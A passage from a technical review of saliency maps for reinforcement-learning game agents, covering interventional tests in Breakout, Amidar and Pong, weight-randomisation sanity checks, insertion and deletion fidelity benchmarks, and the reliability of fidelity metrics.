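This is good evidence that the network does not respond to tunnels in the same way everywhere. But the group presented it as pictures, without reporting the size of the effect or how many frames showed it, and the evidence comes from one agent.

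The experiment also measured only saliency, not where the ball went, so it did not test the behaviour in the claim, which is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. An agent might aim at tunnels on both sides while its network relies on different pixels for each. Another agent's saliency map might follow the tunnel perfectly even though the agent sends the ball to the same place every time.

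Tosch's group came closer to measuring aiming. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel blocked only by that brick. They then recorded the median number of steps the agent took to hit it. An agent that could aim at tunnels should finish them quickly wherever they are, or at least show some symmetry between left and right. Their agent, trained with a different method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), cleared one central column very quickly. It was somewhat slower in the column to the left and for some bricks in the upper left, and it took about equally long for all the rest. The medians ranged from 17 to 400 steps. When they watched the agent play, it hit the ball to predictable places however the bricks were arranged.

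Even these times mix aiming with habit. A brick in the path of the agent's usual shot will disappear quickly whether or not the agent responds to the tunnel. A cleaner measure starts from the same saved moment with the tunnel in different columns and compares how often the next shot reaches column *c*:

$$\text{aim}(c) = P(\text{reaches } c \mid \text{tunnel at } c) - P(\text{reaches } c \mid \text{tunnel elsewhere})$$

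Suppose 30% of shots reach the right-hand column when the tunnel is there, and 30% also reach it when the tunnel is on the left. Then the agent has a habit of hitting to the right and isn't aiming at the tunnel. If the shares are 30% and 10%, the tunnel's position affects where the ball goes. Repeating this comparison for every column would show whether the agent aims at all tunnels, some or none.

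### The false score in Amidar

In Amidar, as in Pac-Man, the player has to travel along every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The player's sprite was almost always salient. To the group's surprise, the on-screen score was often just as salient, and for whole episodes. One possible reason is that the agent has learned to associate a rising score with reward. Another is that it uses the score to tell where it is on a memorised route, since the game is deterministic and the same score always comes up at the same point of a familiar run. The group hypothesised that the agent uses the score to guide it around the board, and so follows similar paths from game to game.

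They altered the score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

For each change, they tracked the agent's accumulated reward and the average saliency in a 25 × 15 pixel box around the score. They measured both over the first 1,000 steps of an episode and averaged 50 samples.

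All four changes altered the reward over time, usually because the agent died early. According to the group, the two that degraded the agent's play were those that scrambled the order of the scores (the resets and the random numbers). But the saliency on the score over time stayed very close to what it was in the unaltered game.

The group also measured how far reward and saliency each differed from the unaltered game at each step, then correlated the two differences. For object maps, the coefficients were 0.274 for the resets, 0.142 for random numbers, 0.041 for a fixed score and 0.119 for a falling one. The text describes all but one of these as insignificant, but the full results in the appendix give p-values far below 0.01 for all but the fixed score. Blur maps gave coefficients between −0.10 and −0.02, and gradient maps gave 0.26 to 0.29 for random numbers, a fixed score and a falling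 score.

The relationships are still weak. A correlation of 0.274 accounts for about 7.5% of the variation. The p-values match those from 1,000 independent observations, but successive steps of a game are very similar, so the p-values overstate the evidence. The group's handling of deaths also distorts the results. When an agent died before step 1,000, the group carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero. These zeros reflect the end of the game, not anything about the network. Comparing only the steps at which the agent was alive in both versions would avoid this problem.

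The experiment refutes one inference, that unchanged saliency on the score means the agent is playing in the same way. Atrey's group calls behaviour "underdetermined" by saliency. This is because saliency measures how strongly the digits affect the network's output, whereas the return depends on which actions they favour. A false score can have as much influence as the true one and lead the agent into an enemy.

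The agent lost reward when the display showed a false score, which confirms that the agent depends on the score and is consistent with the map marking it. The display can affect the agent's choices only through the screen, so a false number should have done no harm if the agent had ignored those pixels.

The result also doesn't refute the hypothesis that the score guides the agent, since an agent guided by a false score should play worse. It may count against the stricter version, in which the agent uses each score to look up its next move. A fixed score contains no information about progress, so it should harm such an agent's play at least as much as a scrambled score does. But the group didn't measure whether the agent follows similar paths, which is the behaviour named in the hypothesis. Testing that would mean comparing the agent's positions in the maze with and without the false score.

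An unfamiliar display might also disrupt the network in some general way unrelated to guidance. The experimenter could check this by making equally large changes to a part of the screen with low saliency. If the agent plays as before, general disruption becomes a less likely explanation.

### The distance to enemies in Amidar

The third hypothesis came from the impression that enemies grow more salient as they approach the player. In the template, the claim is that enemies are salient, so the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and therefore avoids collisions.

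Atrey's group first checked the impression against 1,000 frames of ordinary play. For each of the five enemies, they measured saliency and distance from the player, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. Then they moved salient enemies closer to the player and further away, and measured saliency again. If closeness raises saliency, the correlation between distance and saliency should be negative. In the table, † marks a p-value below 0.05.

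| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 † | −0.126 † |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 † | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 † | −0.022 | −0.283 † | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 † | −0.028 | −0.320 † | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 † | 0.032 |

The paper's text reports no correlation between distance and saliency, which is too strong for object maps in ordinary play. Enemies 3 and 4 have small but significant correlations in opposite directions. Enemy 4 was more salient when close, and enemy 3 when far away. This inconsistency is a better argument against the hypothesis than the reported lack of correlation. The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.0298, because the reported p-value is 0.35 and a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would have a tiny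 one.

The blur maps are more of a problem for the paper's conclusion. All five correlations in ordinary play are negative and significant, so the viewers had some reason for their impression. The blur may have produced part of these correlations, since a patch centred on an enemy next to the player also blurs the player, who is nearly always salient. Gradient maps also gave negative but weaker correlations for all five enemies (−0.055 to −0.145).

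Most of the relationship disappears when the experimenter moves the enemies, which supports the group's wider point about correlation and cause. An enemy may tend to come close in parts of the maze where its saliency is high for some other reason. But the test was not very sensitive, because the reported coefficients and p-values imply samples of only about 110 to 150 positions for four of the enemies. With so few positions, a true correlation of 0.1 would usually go undetected. Enemy 1, which was salient more often and so supplied more data, does show a significant effect in the blur maps. For the gradient maps, every value under intervention is zero, including the p-values. An ordinary regression can't produce zero coefficients with zero p-values, so these rows can't be used as evidence of no effect.

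A straight-line fit could also miss the effect that matters most. If an enemy affects the agent's decision only within a few steps of the player, saliency will be flat over most distances and rise only at the shortest ones. Comparing near enemies with all the others would better test the claim that the agent "identifies enemies close to it".

As in the Breakout test, the group didn't measure the behaviour in the claim, which here was avoiding collisions. Tosch's group came closer to measuring this with an agent trained by the same method, A2C. They placed the enemies near the player at the start and gave them different movement rules. The agent did surprisingly well, but only because it began the game by using the jump button, which lets the player pass enemies. Once the group disabled jumping, the agent died quickly under every rule except the fixed loops it had met in training. They concluded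 that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies.

### How far the three tests reach

Huber and colleagues objected that people had to inspect maps both to form the hypotheses and to check them, which takes a lot of effort. People did choose all three hypotheses by eye. The objection to the checking is true of the Breakout test, where the result is a set of pictures. It is less fair to the Amidar tests, in which a program averaged saliency inside a box and the conclusions came from rewards and regressions.

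Their other objection is harder to answer. A claim can fail because the map marked the wrong pixels or because the viewer misread a correct map. Atrey's tests can't distinguish the two because they never check the map on its own. In the Amidar score test, the fall in reward suggests that the viewer misread the map, or at least trusted the brightness of the patch too much. In the Breakout test, either explanation is possible.

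Atrey's group concluded that saliency maps are tools for exploring, not explaining. The tests show that persuasive readings can fail, which is enough reason to ask for an experiment, but they don't show how often this happens. The three hypotheses cover two games and one training method, and only the tunnel claim was well known. The group called its choice of model arbitrary and stressed the method over the findings. It also warned that repeated interventions would work badly on recurrent agents, which may carry traces of one change into the next.

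The paper is still a standard reference. Saulières refers readers to it for a detailed analysis of saliency maps in this field. In 2025 Beylier and colleagues likewise described saliency maps of agents as primarily an exploratory tool and set out to make the maps more systematic.

### The hidden opponent in Pong

Later researchers have used the same approach on other agents, most clearly Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained Pong agents that scored highly and had sensible-looking saliency maps. Blüml and colleagues describe how maps of such agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would naturally think the agent follows the ball and moves its paddle to meet it.

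The game's built-in opponent also follows the ball, so its paddle is nearly always at the ball's height. An agent can therefore place its own paddle by looking at the opponent's. To test whether the agent did this, Delfosse's group made the opponent invisible but left it playing as usual. The agent could still see the ball but failed to catch it.

Removing a paddle from the screen creates an image the agent has never seen, which might by itself lower its performance. A second version of the game, called LazyEnemy, reduces this problem. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still. Each frame looks like ordinary Pong, but the opponent's vertical position no longer indicates the ball's. The agent's performance fell in this version too.

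The map had correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but the viewer was wrong about how the agent used it. An altered opponent like LazyEnemy could also test whether the Pong agent from Greydanus's group was overfitted, as the group suspected. Delfosse's agents were of a different type and their maps looked different, so the result from those agents doesn't settle that question.

### Making the game easier

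An agent may fail in a changed game simply because the game has become harder. Blüml's group tried to rule this out by using simplifications, which are changes that people can handle without their scores falling. For example, one version of Kangaroo has no deadly monkeys or coconuts, and in one version of Frostbite the ice blocks that the player jumps on don't move.

The human comparison used 128 participants (the paper also gives the figure as 134) and 15 games with one variation each. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. Their scores were higher on the variation than on the original for 13 games, slightly lower for Bankheist and clearly lower for Ms. Pac-Man. The agents did much worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the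 15 games.

These results show that high scores often depend on features of the training game that a human player could do without, but a fall in score doesn't identify which feature mattered. Stopping all the cars in Freeway changes their motion, their spacing over time and when gaps open, and an agent could have relied on any of these. The LazyEnemy test is more informative about strategy because it breaks one link that the experimenters had named in advance.

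### Predictions about the value estimate

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested an agent's estimate of the state value in a similar way. They used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and eventually mines a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. They took many saved states and created four versions of each, with and without a diamond in view and with and without the pickaxe. They predicted that the estimate would be highest when both were present.

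The prediction held in 95.61% of cases. The equivalent prediction for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, held in 87.67%, and a ripe plant had a higher value than an unripe one in 99.31%. Guessing would be right 25% of the time for the first two predictions and 50% for the third. The team also excluded states where the agent had the materials to make an iron pickaxe immediately, because a diamond would have some value there even if the agent didn't have the pickaxe yet.

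A high success rate on the diamond test doesn't quite prove that the network has learned the rule. A network that added value separately for a diamond and a pickaxe would also rank the state with both highest. This is less likely here because, in the team's other tests, extra items in the inventory usually lowered the estimate. But a direct test would be to check whether the diamond adds more value with the pickaxe than without it. Naderi's group did make this kind of comparison for water and food. They predicted that nearby water would add most to the estimate when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health, and this held in 82.25% of cases. The figure for food was 83.24%.

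These tests measure the predictions of one agent trained with PPO. They don't show that the agent goes to fetch the diamond. They improve on the usual reading of a map because the researchers stated the expected order first, and a program could then count the failures.

### Choosing situations and controls

Testing one altered scene is rarely enough, because the same object can matter in one situation and not in another. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gives an example from a physics puzzle where the solver must launch a green ball. The software saves a moment in mid-flight and continues from it several times, once unchanged and once with each alteration. In one layout, the solution bounces the ball off a deflector. Removing the deflector makes the solution fail, while shrinking the red ball that starts the motion makes no difference. In another layout, the red ball launches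 the green one directly, so shrinking the red ball makes the solution fail and removing the deflector makes no difference.

Researchers can also intervene on the agent's actions. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly disturbed an agent's actions during play, recorded the effect on total reward and fitted a simpler causal model to the results. They tried this on pendulum control and robot table tennis. Such a test can show which patterns of action lead to success or failure, but not which objects on the screen led the agent to choose those actions, so it complements tests that change the game's state.

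*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) sets stricter conditions for causal claims. In its experiment, a sender passes a message to a receiver, and the experimenters replace the message while holding the receiver's situation fixed. A claim has to pass six checks in order: diversity, a positive control, necessity, generalisation, causality and the absence of other channels. The experimenters register the verdict for each check in advance. The paper limits its result to this one designed game.

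The Amidar experiment would have benefited from a positive control, a case in which the experimenter already knows that the effect exists. The experimenter could write a simple policy that reacts to any enemy within five steps, compute its saliency maps and move the enemies in the same way. If the regression found no effect of distance for that policy either, finding none for the trained agent would mean very little.

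## How to check that a map depends on the agent and marks what matters to it

Atrey's tests could not distinguish a faulty map from a misread one. Two numerical checks examine the map alone, before anyone interprets it, though neither measures the agent's behaviour. The parameter-randomisation check replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and measures how much the map changes. Insertion and deletion tests reveal or remove pixels in order of their saliency scores and record how the network's output responds.

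### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the randomisation check for image classifiers. A trained network differs from an untrained one of the same design only in its weights. If both give nearly the same map, the map can't show what the network has learned. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the map of an image for the trained network.
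2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer back as well, recompute, and carry on until no learned weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

The group measured similarity in several ways. Rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the ranks. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern inside a small window that slides across both maps. A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) records edge directions in each small cell of a map, and the group correlated the histograms of the two maps. To find out what counts as a low value, they also compared maps with random noise. The average similarities were close to zero, with none above 0.08.

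Plain gradient maps changed substantially as the network's weights became random, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. For one X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age, its maps for a trained network and for one with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

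Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between those two images. In a photograph of a bird, the outline stayed visible after the group had randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, so a user who ignores the signs would see little change. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost at once, because randomising the layers had scrambled the signs.

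Many of these maps also looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model or training. Adebayo's group explained the resemblance using a network with a single convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which filter positions around it are active. Within a uniform area, these positions are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes, so the edge appears on the map even if the filter is random.

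Multiplying by the input causes a further problem on Atari screens. A black pixel has the value zero, so its product with the gradient is zero whatever the agent's weights. Adebayo and colleagues cite a result that one common version of LRP equals gradient times input in networks with ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) and no bias terms. Such an LRP map would leave the black background dark and pick out the objects even for an untrained agent.

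The group also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled set, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Agents have no labels to shuffle, and work on agents has mostly used the check that randomises weights.

### Uncovering the pixels in order

An insertion test begins with every pixel in a frame hidden. The experimenter uncovers the pixels with the highest scores, runs the network, and repeats with the next group until the whole frame is visible. If the map marks the right pixels, the output returns early and the area under the output curve is large. A deletion test starts from the full frame and hides the highest-scored pixels first, so a small area is better.

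Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man frame has four regions and, with all of them hidden, the Q-value of the chosen action is 0.1 times its value for the full frame. Uncovering the player adds 0.6 to this fraction, the pellets add another 0.6, a wall adds 0.1 and a ghost subtracts 0.4, which brings the total to 1.

| Order of regions | Insertion curve | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player, pellets, wall, ghost | 0.1, 0.7, 1.3, 1.4, 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
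| Player, pellets, ghost, wall | 0.1, 0.7, 1.3, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Wall, ghost, pellets, player | 0.1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis. In the top row, the average heights over the four steps are 0.4, 1.0, 1.35 and 1.2, so the area is their sum divided by four, or 0.99.

Two maps that are equally right about how strongly each region affects the output could produce the orders in the top two rows. A map with signed scores puts the ghost last because the ghost lowers the value, while a map that scores only the size of the effect puts it third and gets a smaller area. Insertion tests therefore penalise squared scores, such as those of the blur map, even when those scores mark the right places.

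The deletion test gives no extra information in this example, because the two areas in each row sum to 1.1. The tests can disagree only when regions interact, for instance when either of two ghosts is enough on its own to lower the value.

### The randomisation check on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues applied both kinds of check to agents. They describe their study as the first numerical comparison of the fidelity of different saliency maps for agents. They trained a DQN agent on each of four games (Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout) and used 1,000 states from each. DQN plays Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two badly. The five methods were Occlusion Sensitivity, the blur map of Greydanus's group (which the benchmark calls Noise Sensitivity), SARFA, RISE and LIME. They ran LIME with three ways of dividing the frame into superpixels.

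For the randomisation check, they also compared each original map with the new map multiplied by −1 and kept the higher similarity. This is stricter than comparing signed scores once, because a map whose signs have all flipped still marks the same places.

Most of the maps depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient maps in Adebayo's tests. LIME did well on rank correlation and SSIM but kept a very high HOG similarity. This is probably an artefact, because LIME divides a frame into the same superpixels whatever the weights are, so the superpixel borders produce edges in the same places on every map.

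The blur map hardly changed when the group randomised the output layer, which is a serious fault because that layer turns the network's internal activity into action values. Occlusion Sensitivity works in nearly the same way and didn't have this problem. To find the cause, the group changed one component of the blur method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but the maps depended far more on the learned weights when the group replaced the squared change over all actions with Occlusion's score, which depends only on the chosen action.

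Huber's group thinks that the original score measures a general increase in entropy across the outputs. The algebra points the same way. Let Δ*h* be the change that a blurred patch causes in the last hidden layer, and let *W* be the output weights, so that the outputs change by *W*Δ*h*. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², and there are *m* actions, the expected score is

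$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,\sigma^2\,\lVert \Delta h\rVert^2$$

The score then reflects how much the patch disturbs the hidden layer, and the particular random weights hardly matter. If the trained weights are spread fairly evenly over the hidden units, the original map reflects the same disturbance, so the two maps look alike.

Randomising output weights can change a Q-drop map without changing a squared-change map. Suppose hiding patch A lowers one hidden unit by 2, and hiding patch B lowers another by 1. With three actions and output weights of 1 or −1, half the sum of squared changes is always ½(4 + 4 + 4) = 6 for A and ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5 for B. The Q-drop for the chosen action depends on the weights from the two units to that action. If they are (1, 1), A scores 2 and B scores 1. If randomisation changes them to (−1, 1), A scores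 −2 and B still scores 1, so the ranking reverses.

Even a faithful map can't change everywhere. Covering a black background with a black patch leaves the frame unchanged, so the output doesn't change in any network, trained or random. Part of the similarity between maps on Atari frames may therefore come from how empty the screen is, which complicates comparisons with results on photographs. Experimenters could avoid this by comparing the maps only where the perturbation alters the frame.

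### The insertion test on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 of the frame's 7,056 pixels at each step. They left out deletion because they considered it too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. They hid pixels with either black, which removes objects from most Atari screens, or random noise.

They also measured two outputs. One was the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value for the full frame. The other was a version of the advantage. Under the usual definition, the chosen action of an agent that always takes the highest Q-value has an advantage of zero, because its Q-value is also the state value. The group therefore subtracted the plain average over all actions:

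$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} q(I,a')$$

The group considered rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1, but this gave the widest spread of results. The agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a fully hidden frame than to the real one, and in those cases rescaling turned the curve upside down.

For a baseline, they gave every pixel a random score and ran the same test. These are the Ms. Pac-Man results, as means and standard deviations over the 1,000 states:

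| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black patches) | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 1.23 ± 1.6 | 0.54 ± 1.3 | −0.52 ± 1.2 |
| Blur | 0.66 ± 0.8 | 0.15 ± 0.3 | 0.75 ± 0.7 | −0.03 ± 0.8 |
| SARFA (black circles) | 0.83 ± 1.8 | 1.70 ± 0.8 | 0.76 ± 1.2 | −0.74 ± 1.3 |
| RISE | 1.01 ± 1.8 | 0.21 ± 0.4 | 1.10 ± 2.0 | −0.01 ± 1.1 |
| LIME (Felzenszwalb) | 2.83 ± 5.3 | 0.64 ± 0.7 | 0.46 ± 0.7 | −0.43 ± 1.2 |
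| LIME (Quickshift) | 2.49 ± 4.7 | 0.94 ± 0.5 | 0.67 ± 1.1 | −0.44 ± 1.0 |
| LIME (SLIC) | 2.47 ± 4.4 | 0.67 ± 0.5 | 0.62 ± 1.1 | −0.36 ± 1.1 |
| Random scores | 0.53 ± 0.8 | 0.06 ± 0.3 | 0.85 ± 1.5 | −0.22 ± 1.0 |

With black, every method beats the random maps on both outputs. Occlusion is best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage. With noise, only RISE beats the random maps on the Q-value, and only RISE and the blur map beat them on the advantage.

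In Frostbite with black, Occlusion again scores best on the Q-value (5.65 against 0.51 for random maps) and SARFA on the advantage (1.22 against 0.16). In Space Invaders, SARFA is also best on the advantage (0.59 against 0.13), but LIME with SLIC superpixels narrowly beats Occlusion on the Q-value. With noise, random maps have the highest advantage scores in both games. Breakout is an exception to most of these patterns, as the LIME variants do best on most measures and the results vary most from state to state.

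Every Q-value curve ends at 1 and the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, so an average area of 3.08 means that some curves climb well above 1 before the end. For many partly hidden frames, the agent must have predicted a higher return than for the real screen. This could be because Occlusion has signed scores and reveals the ghosts last, as in the worked example, or because the agent's estimates for half-black screens are unreliable, but the area alone can't distinguish the two.

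The choice of settings also affected the results. The group tuned all five methods on the insertion test, using ten Ms. Pac-Man states, and then scored them on the same test. The random maps were not tuned, so the methods' margins over them are probably slightly too large, at least for Ms. Pac-Man. However, the limit of three seconds per map lowered some methods' scores. In the tuning runs, SARFA with black circles of radius 1 reached a combined score of 7.03 but took 12 seconds per map. The benchmark used radius 2, which scored 1.46. The limit also reduced Occlusion's score from 6.76 to 2.33.

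### Matching the perturbation to the test

The group suspected that Occlusion and SARFA did poorly under noise because both had hidden pixels with black when making their maps. They repeated the tests using grey patches for Occlusion and blurred circles for SARFA. In Ms. Pac-Man, Occlusion's Q-value score under noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but its score under black fell from 3.08 to 0.32, below that of the random maps. SARFA's advantage score under noise rose from −0.74 to 1.12, and its score under black fell from 1.70 to 0.23.

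This makes the benchmark partly circular. A map made by blacking out patches does well when the test also uses black, because both measure nearly the same thing. The scores are still informative, since a map made by blacking out one small patch at a time won't necessarily give a good ordering when most of the frame is black. But a low score may only mean that the test and the map used different perturbations. RISE came closest to working under all four conditions, though it did considerably worse than Occlusion or SARFA did when their perturbation matched the test's.

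The difference between the two outputs is easier to interpret. None of the SARFA maps the group examined for Ms. Pac-Man marked the on-screen score, while all the other methods frequently marked it. The score is a good indicator of how the game is going, so it affects the state value and raises or lowers the Q-values together. SARFA's softmax cancels changes shared by all the Q-values. Under the game's rules, a player doesn't need the score to choose a move.

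The group observed this in the maps they looked at but did not report a count. A useful follow-up would be to make SARFA maps of the agent in Atrey's Amidar experiment, where false scores harmed the agent's play. If the maps marked the score, that would support the idea that the digits affect the agent's choice of moves as well as its prediction of the return.

### Two versions of SARFA's formula

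The benchmark's preprint and its 2022 journal version define SARFA differently. In the preprint's appendix, Huber and colleagues set *K* equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The journal version sets it to 1 / (1 + the divergence), as Puri's group did.

The difference would matter a great deal if the program used the preprint's formula. In the earlier example with three hidden features, feature B lowered the chosen action's value without disturbing the others, so its divergence was 0 and its SARFA score was 0.62. With the preprint's formula, *K* and the score would both be 0. Feature C's score, which SARFA is supposed to reduce because the feature changes a rival action's value, would rise from 0.48 to 0.56.

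The journal formula also puts the two distributions in the opposite order from Puri's. Because the divergence isn't symmetric, this would change C's score, but only from 0.48 to 0.46.

All the SARFA results in the preprint's tables are unchanged in the journal version. Most likely, the program used the correct formula throughout and the preprint's appendix misstates it. But the tables would also match if the journal version corrected the formula in the text and kept the results of a faulty program. Checking the code that produced the results is the only way to tell, and anyone who reuses that code should check the line that computes the formula before relying on the SARFA scores.

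### What a passed randomisation check is worth

A faithful map must pass the randomisation check, but passing is far from enough to show that a map is faithful. A map could depend on every weight in the network and still mark the wrong pixels. Huber's group didn't tune any settings on the check because it only identifies methods that don't work at all.

The map may also change only because the gradients have become noisier. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. Someone running the check would then mistake the change in a gradient map for dependence on what the network had learned. The paper adds that the outcome may depend on how one randomises the weights. Adebayo's group got the same results with two distributions of random weights,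 which is some reassurance for the networks they tested.

Whether a map passes also depends on how similarity is measured, as LIME's HOG scores and the signs of integrated gradients show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the step-by-step check, on a newer type of image classifier. It finds more similarity with Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than with rank correlation. Researchers have not agreed on how low the similarity must be for a map to pass. Comparing several methods on the same frames, as Huber's group did, is more informative than judging a single similarity score on its own.

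### How reliable the fidelity scores are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested the tests. They used one image classifier, trained on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images. One of their measures was the average fall in the network's confidence *f* as the experimenter replaces pixels one by one:

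$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* replacements, *L* is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A good map gives a high value when the most relevant pixels are replaced first and a low value when the least relevant are replaced first.

The ranking of the methods depended on the replacement colour and on which pixels were replaced first. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did best with the dataset's average colour, and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did best with a random colour. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the ranking was roughly reversed and the edge detector was among the best. This is partly because edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing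 those areas with an average colour removes little information. The test therefore favours a map that contains no information about the network.

The group also tested whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement between images and 0 for chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. With random colours and no edge detector, α was at most 0.28, and it was 0.13 when the most relevant pixels came first.

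This is a particular problem when explaining one puzzling decision. SARFA maps did best on average over 1,000 Ms. Pac-Man states, but SARFA may not give the best map of a particular frame. Many of the benchmark's standard deviations are larger than the means, which also suggests that the average may be a poor guide to a single frame. Tomsett and colleagues stress that their results concern one network and show only that such measures can be unreliable. They recommend using several measures and repeating the reliability checks on one's own model.

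Low agreement between measures could mean that some are good and others bad. Checking this requires a case where the right answer is known. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) used four fidelity measures to score explanations known to be perfectly faithful, and none gave a perfect score. One gave a very low score, and two others gave much higher but still poor ones. The paper suggests that a likely cause is the unfamiliar images created by hiding pixels. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency mAP Comparison* reports that even arguably neutral replacement images affect both the maps and their evaluation.

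### Better ways to remove something

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares saliency methods for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The transformer divides each image into patches and uses attention to combine them, so an experimenter can exclude a patch from the attention calculation. The network then receives no information from that patch and no substitute colour in its place.

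The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for patches removed in random order and in the order given by each of the two strongest methods.

| Way of removing a patch | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, darker than any real scan | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White, brighter than any real scan | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the same scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
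| Excluded from attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods depends on how patches are removed. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row. The comparison with random removal is clearer. With extreme black, removing patches at random lowers the network's confidence almost as fast as removing the supposedly important ones, so the test can hardly distinguish a good map from a useless one. When patches are excluded from attention instead, removing the supposedly important ones lowers confidence much faster than removing random ones.

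The study had only 116 test scans, and the network classified 57% of them correctly. It also reports inconsistent results for one weaker method, GMAR, whose area with patches excluded from attention is 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another.

When the group averaged Grad-CAM maps over all three classes instead of using the map for one class, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the result for the random order. As in the blur map study, the map lost much of its connection with the decision when it combined all the outputs.

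The convolutional agents in Huber's benchmark have no attention calculation, so the experimenter can't exclude a patch from it. Black is a familiar colour on an Atari screen, unlike the extreme black in the MRI study, but an almost entirely black screen is unfamiliar. If the experimenter can edit the game's state, a closer equivalent to excluding patches would be a deletion test on objects. The experimenter would remove the highest-scored object from the game, let the game draw the frame without it, and record the output before removing the next.

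## How to judge the claim that a new saliency method is better

Researchers who propose a saliency method usually claim its maps are better than those of earlier methods. "Better" can mean that the maps look cleaner, agree more with an expert, help users more or have higher fidelity. A method can improve on one of these but not the others, so the evidence has to match the claim.

| Evidence | Question it can answer |
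|---|---|
| Chosen examples | Can the method give a sensible map where an older method doesn't? |
| Planted answer | Does the map mark a cue that the experimenter knows the agent uses? |
| Agreement with experts | Does the map mark what a skilled person considers important? |
| Help to users | Do people do a particular task better with the map than without it? |
| Fidelity scores | Does hiding or revealing the marked inputs change the output as the scores imply? |

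### Chosen examples

Puri and colleagues introduced SARFA with the chess position in which the two older methods highlight White's uninvolved queen. One example is enough to establish the fault, because the fault follows from the older formulas, but it can't show how often the fault matters.

The Go example from Puri's group is harder to assess. Black needs to save three stones that four white stones threaten. The method of Greydanus's group marks almost every stone on the board, the Q-drop marks only a few, and SARFA marks the four white stones and the black stones around them that might help capture them. Puri's group calls SARFA's result correct, but they judge it only against their own account of why the agent made the move. For the Atari comparisons, they used frames that Greydanus's group had published with its code, which gave them less freedom to pick frames that favoured SARFA.

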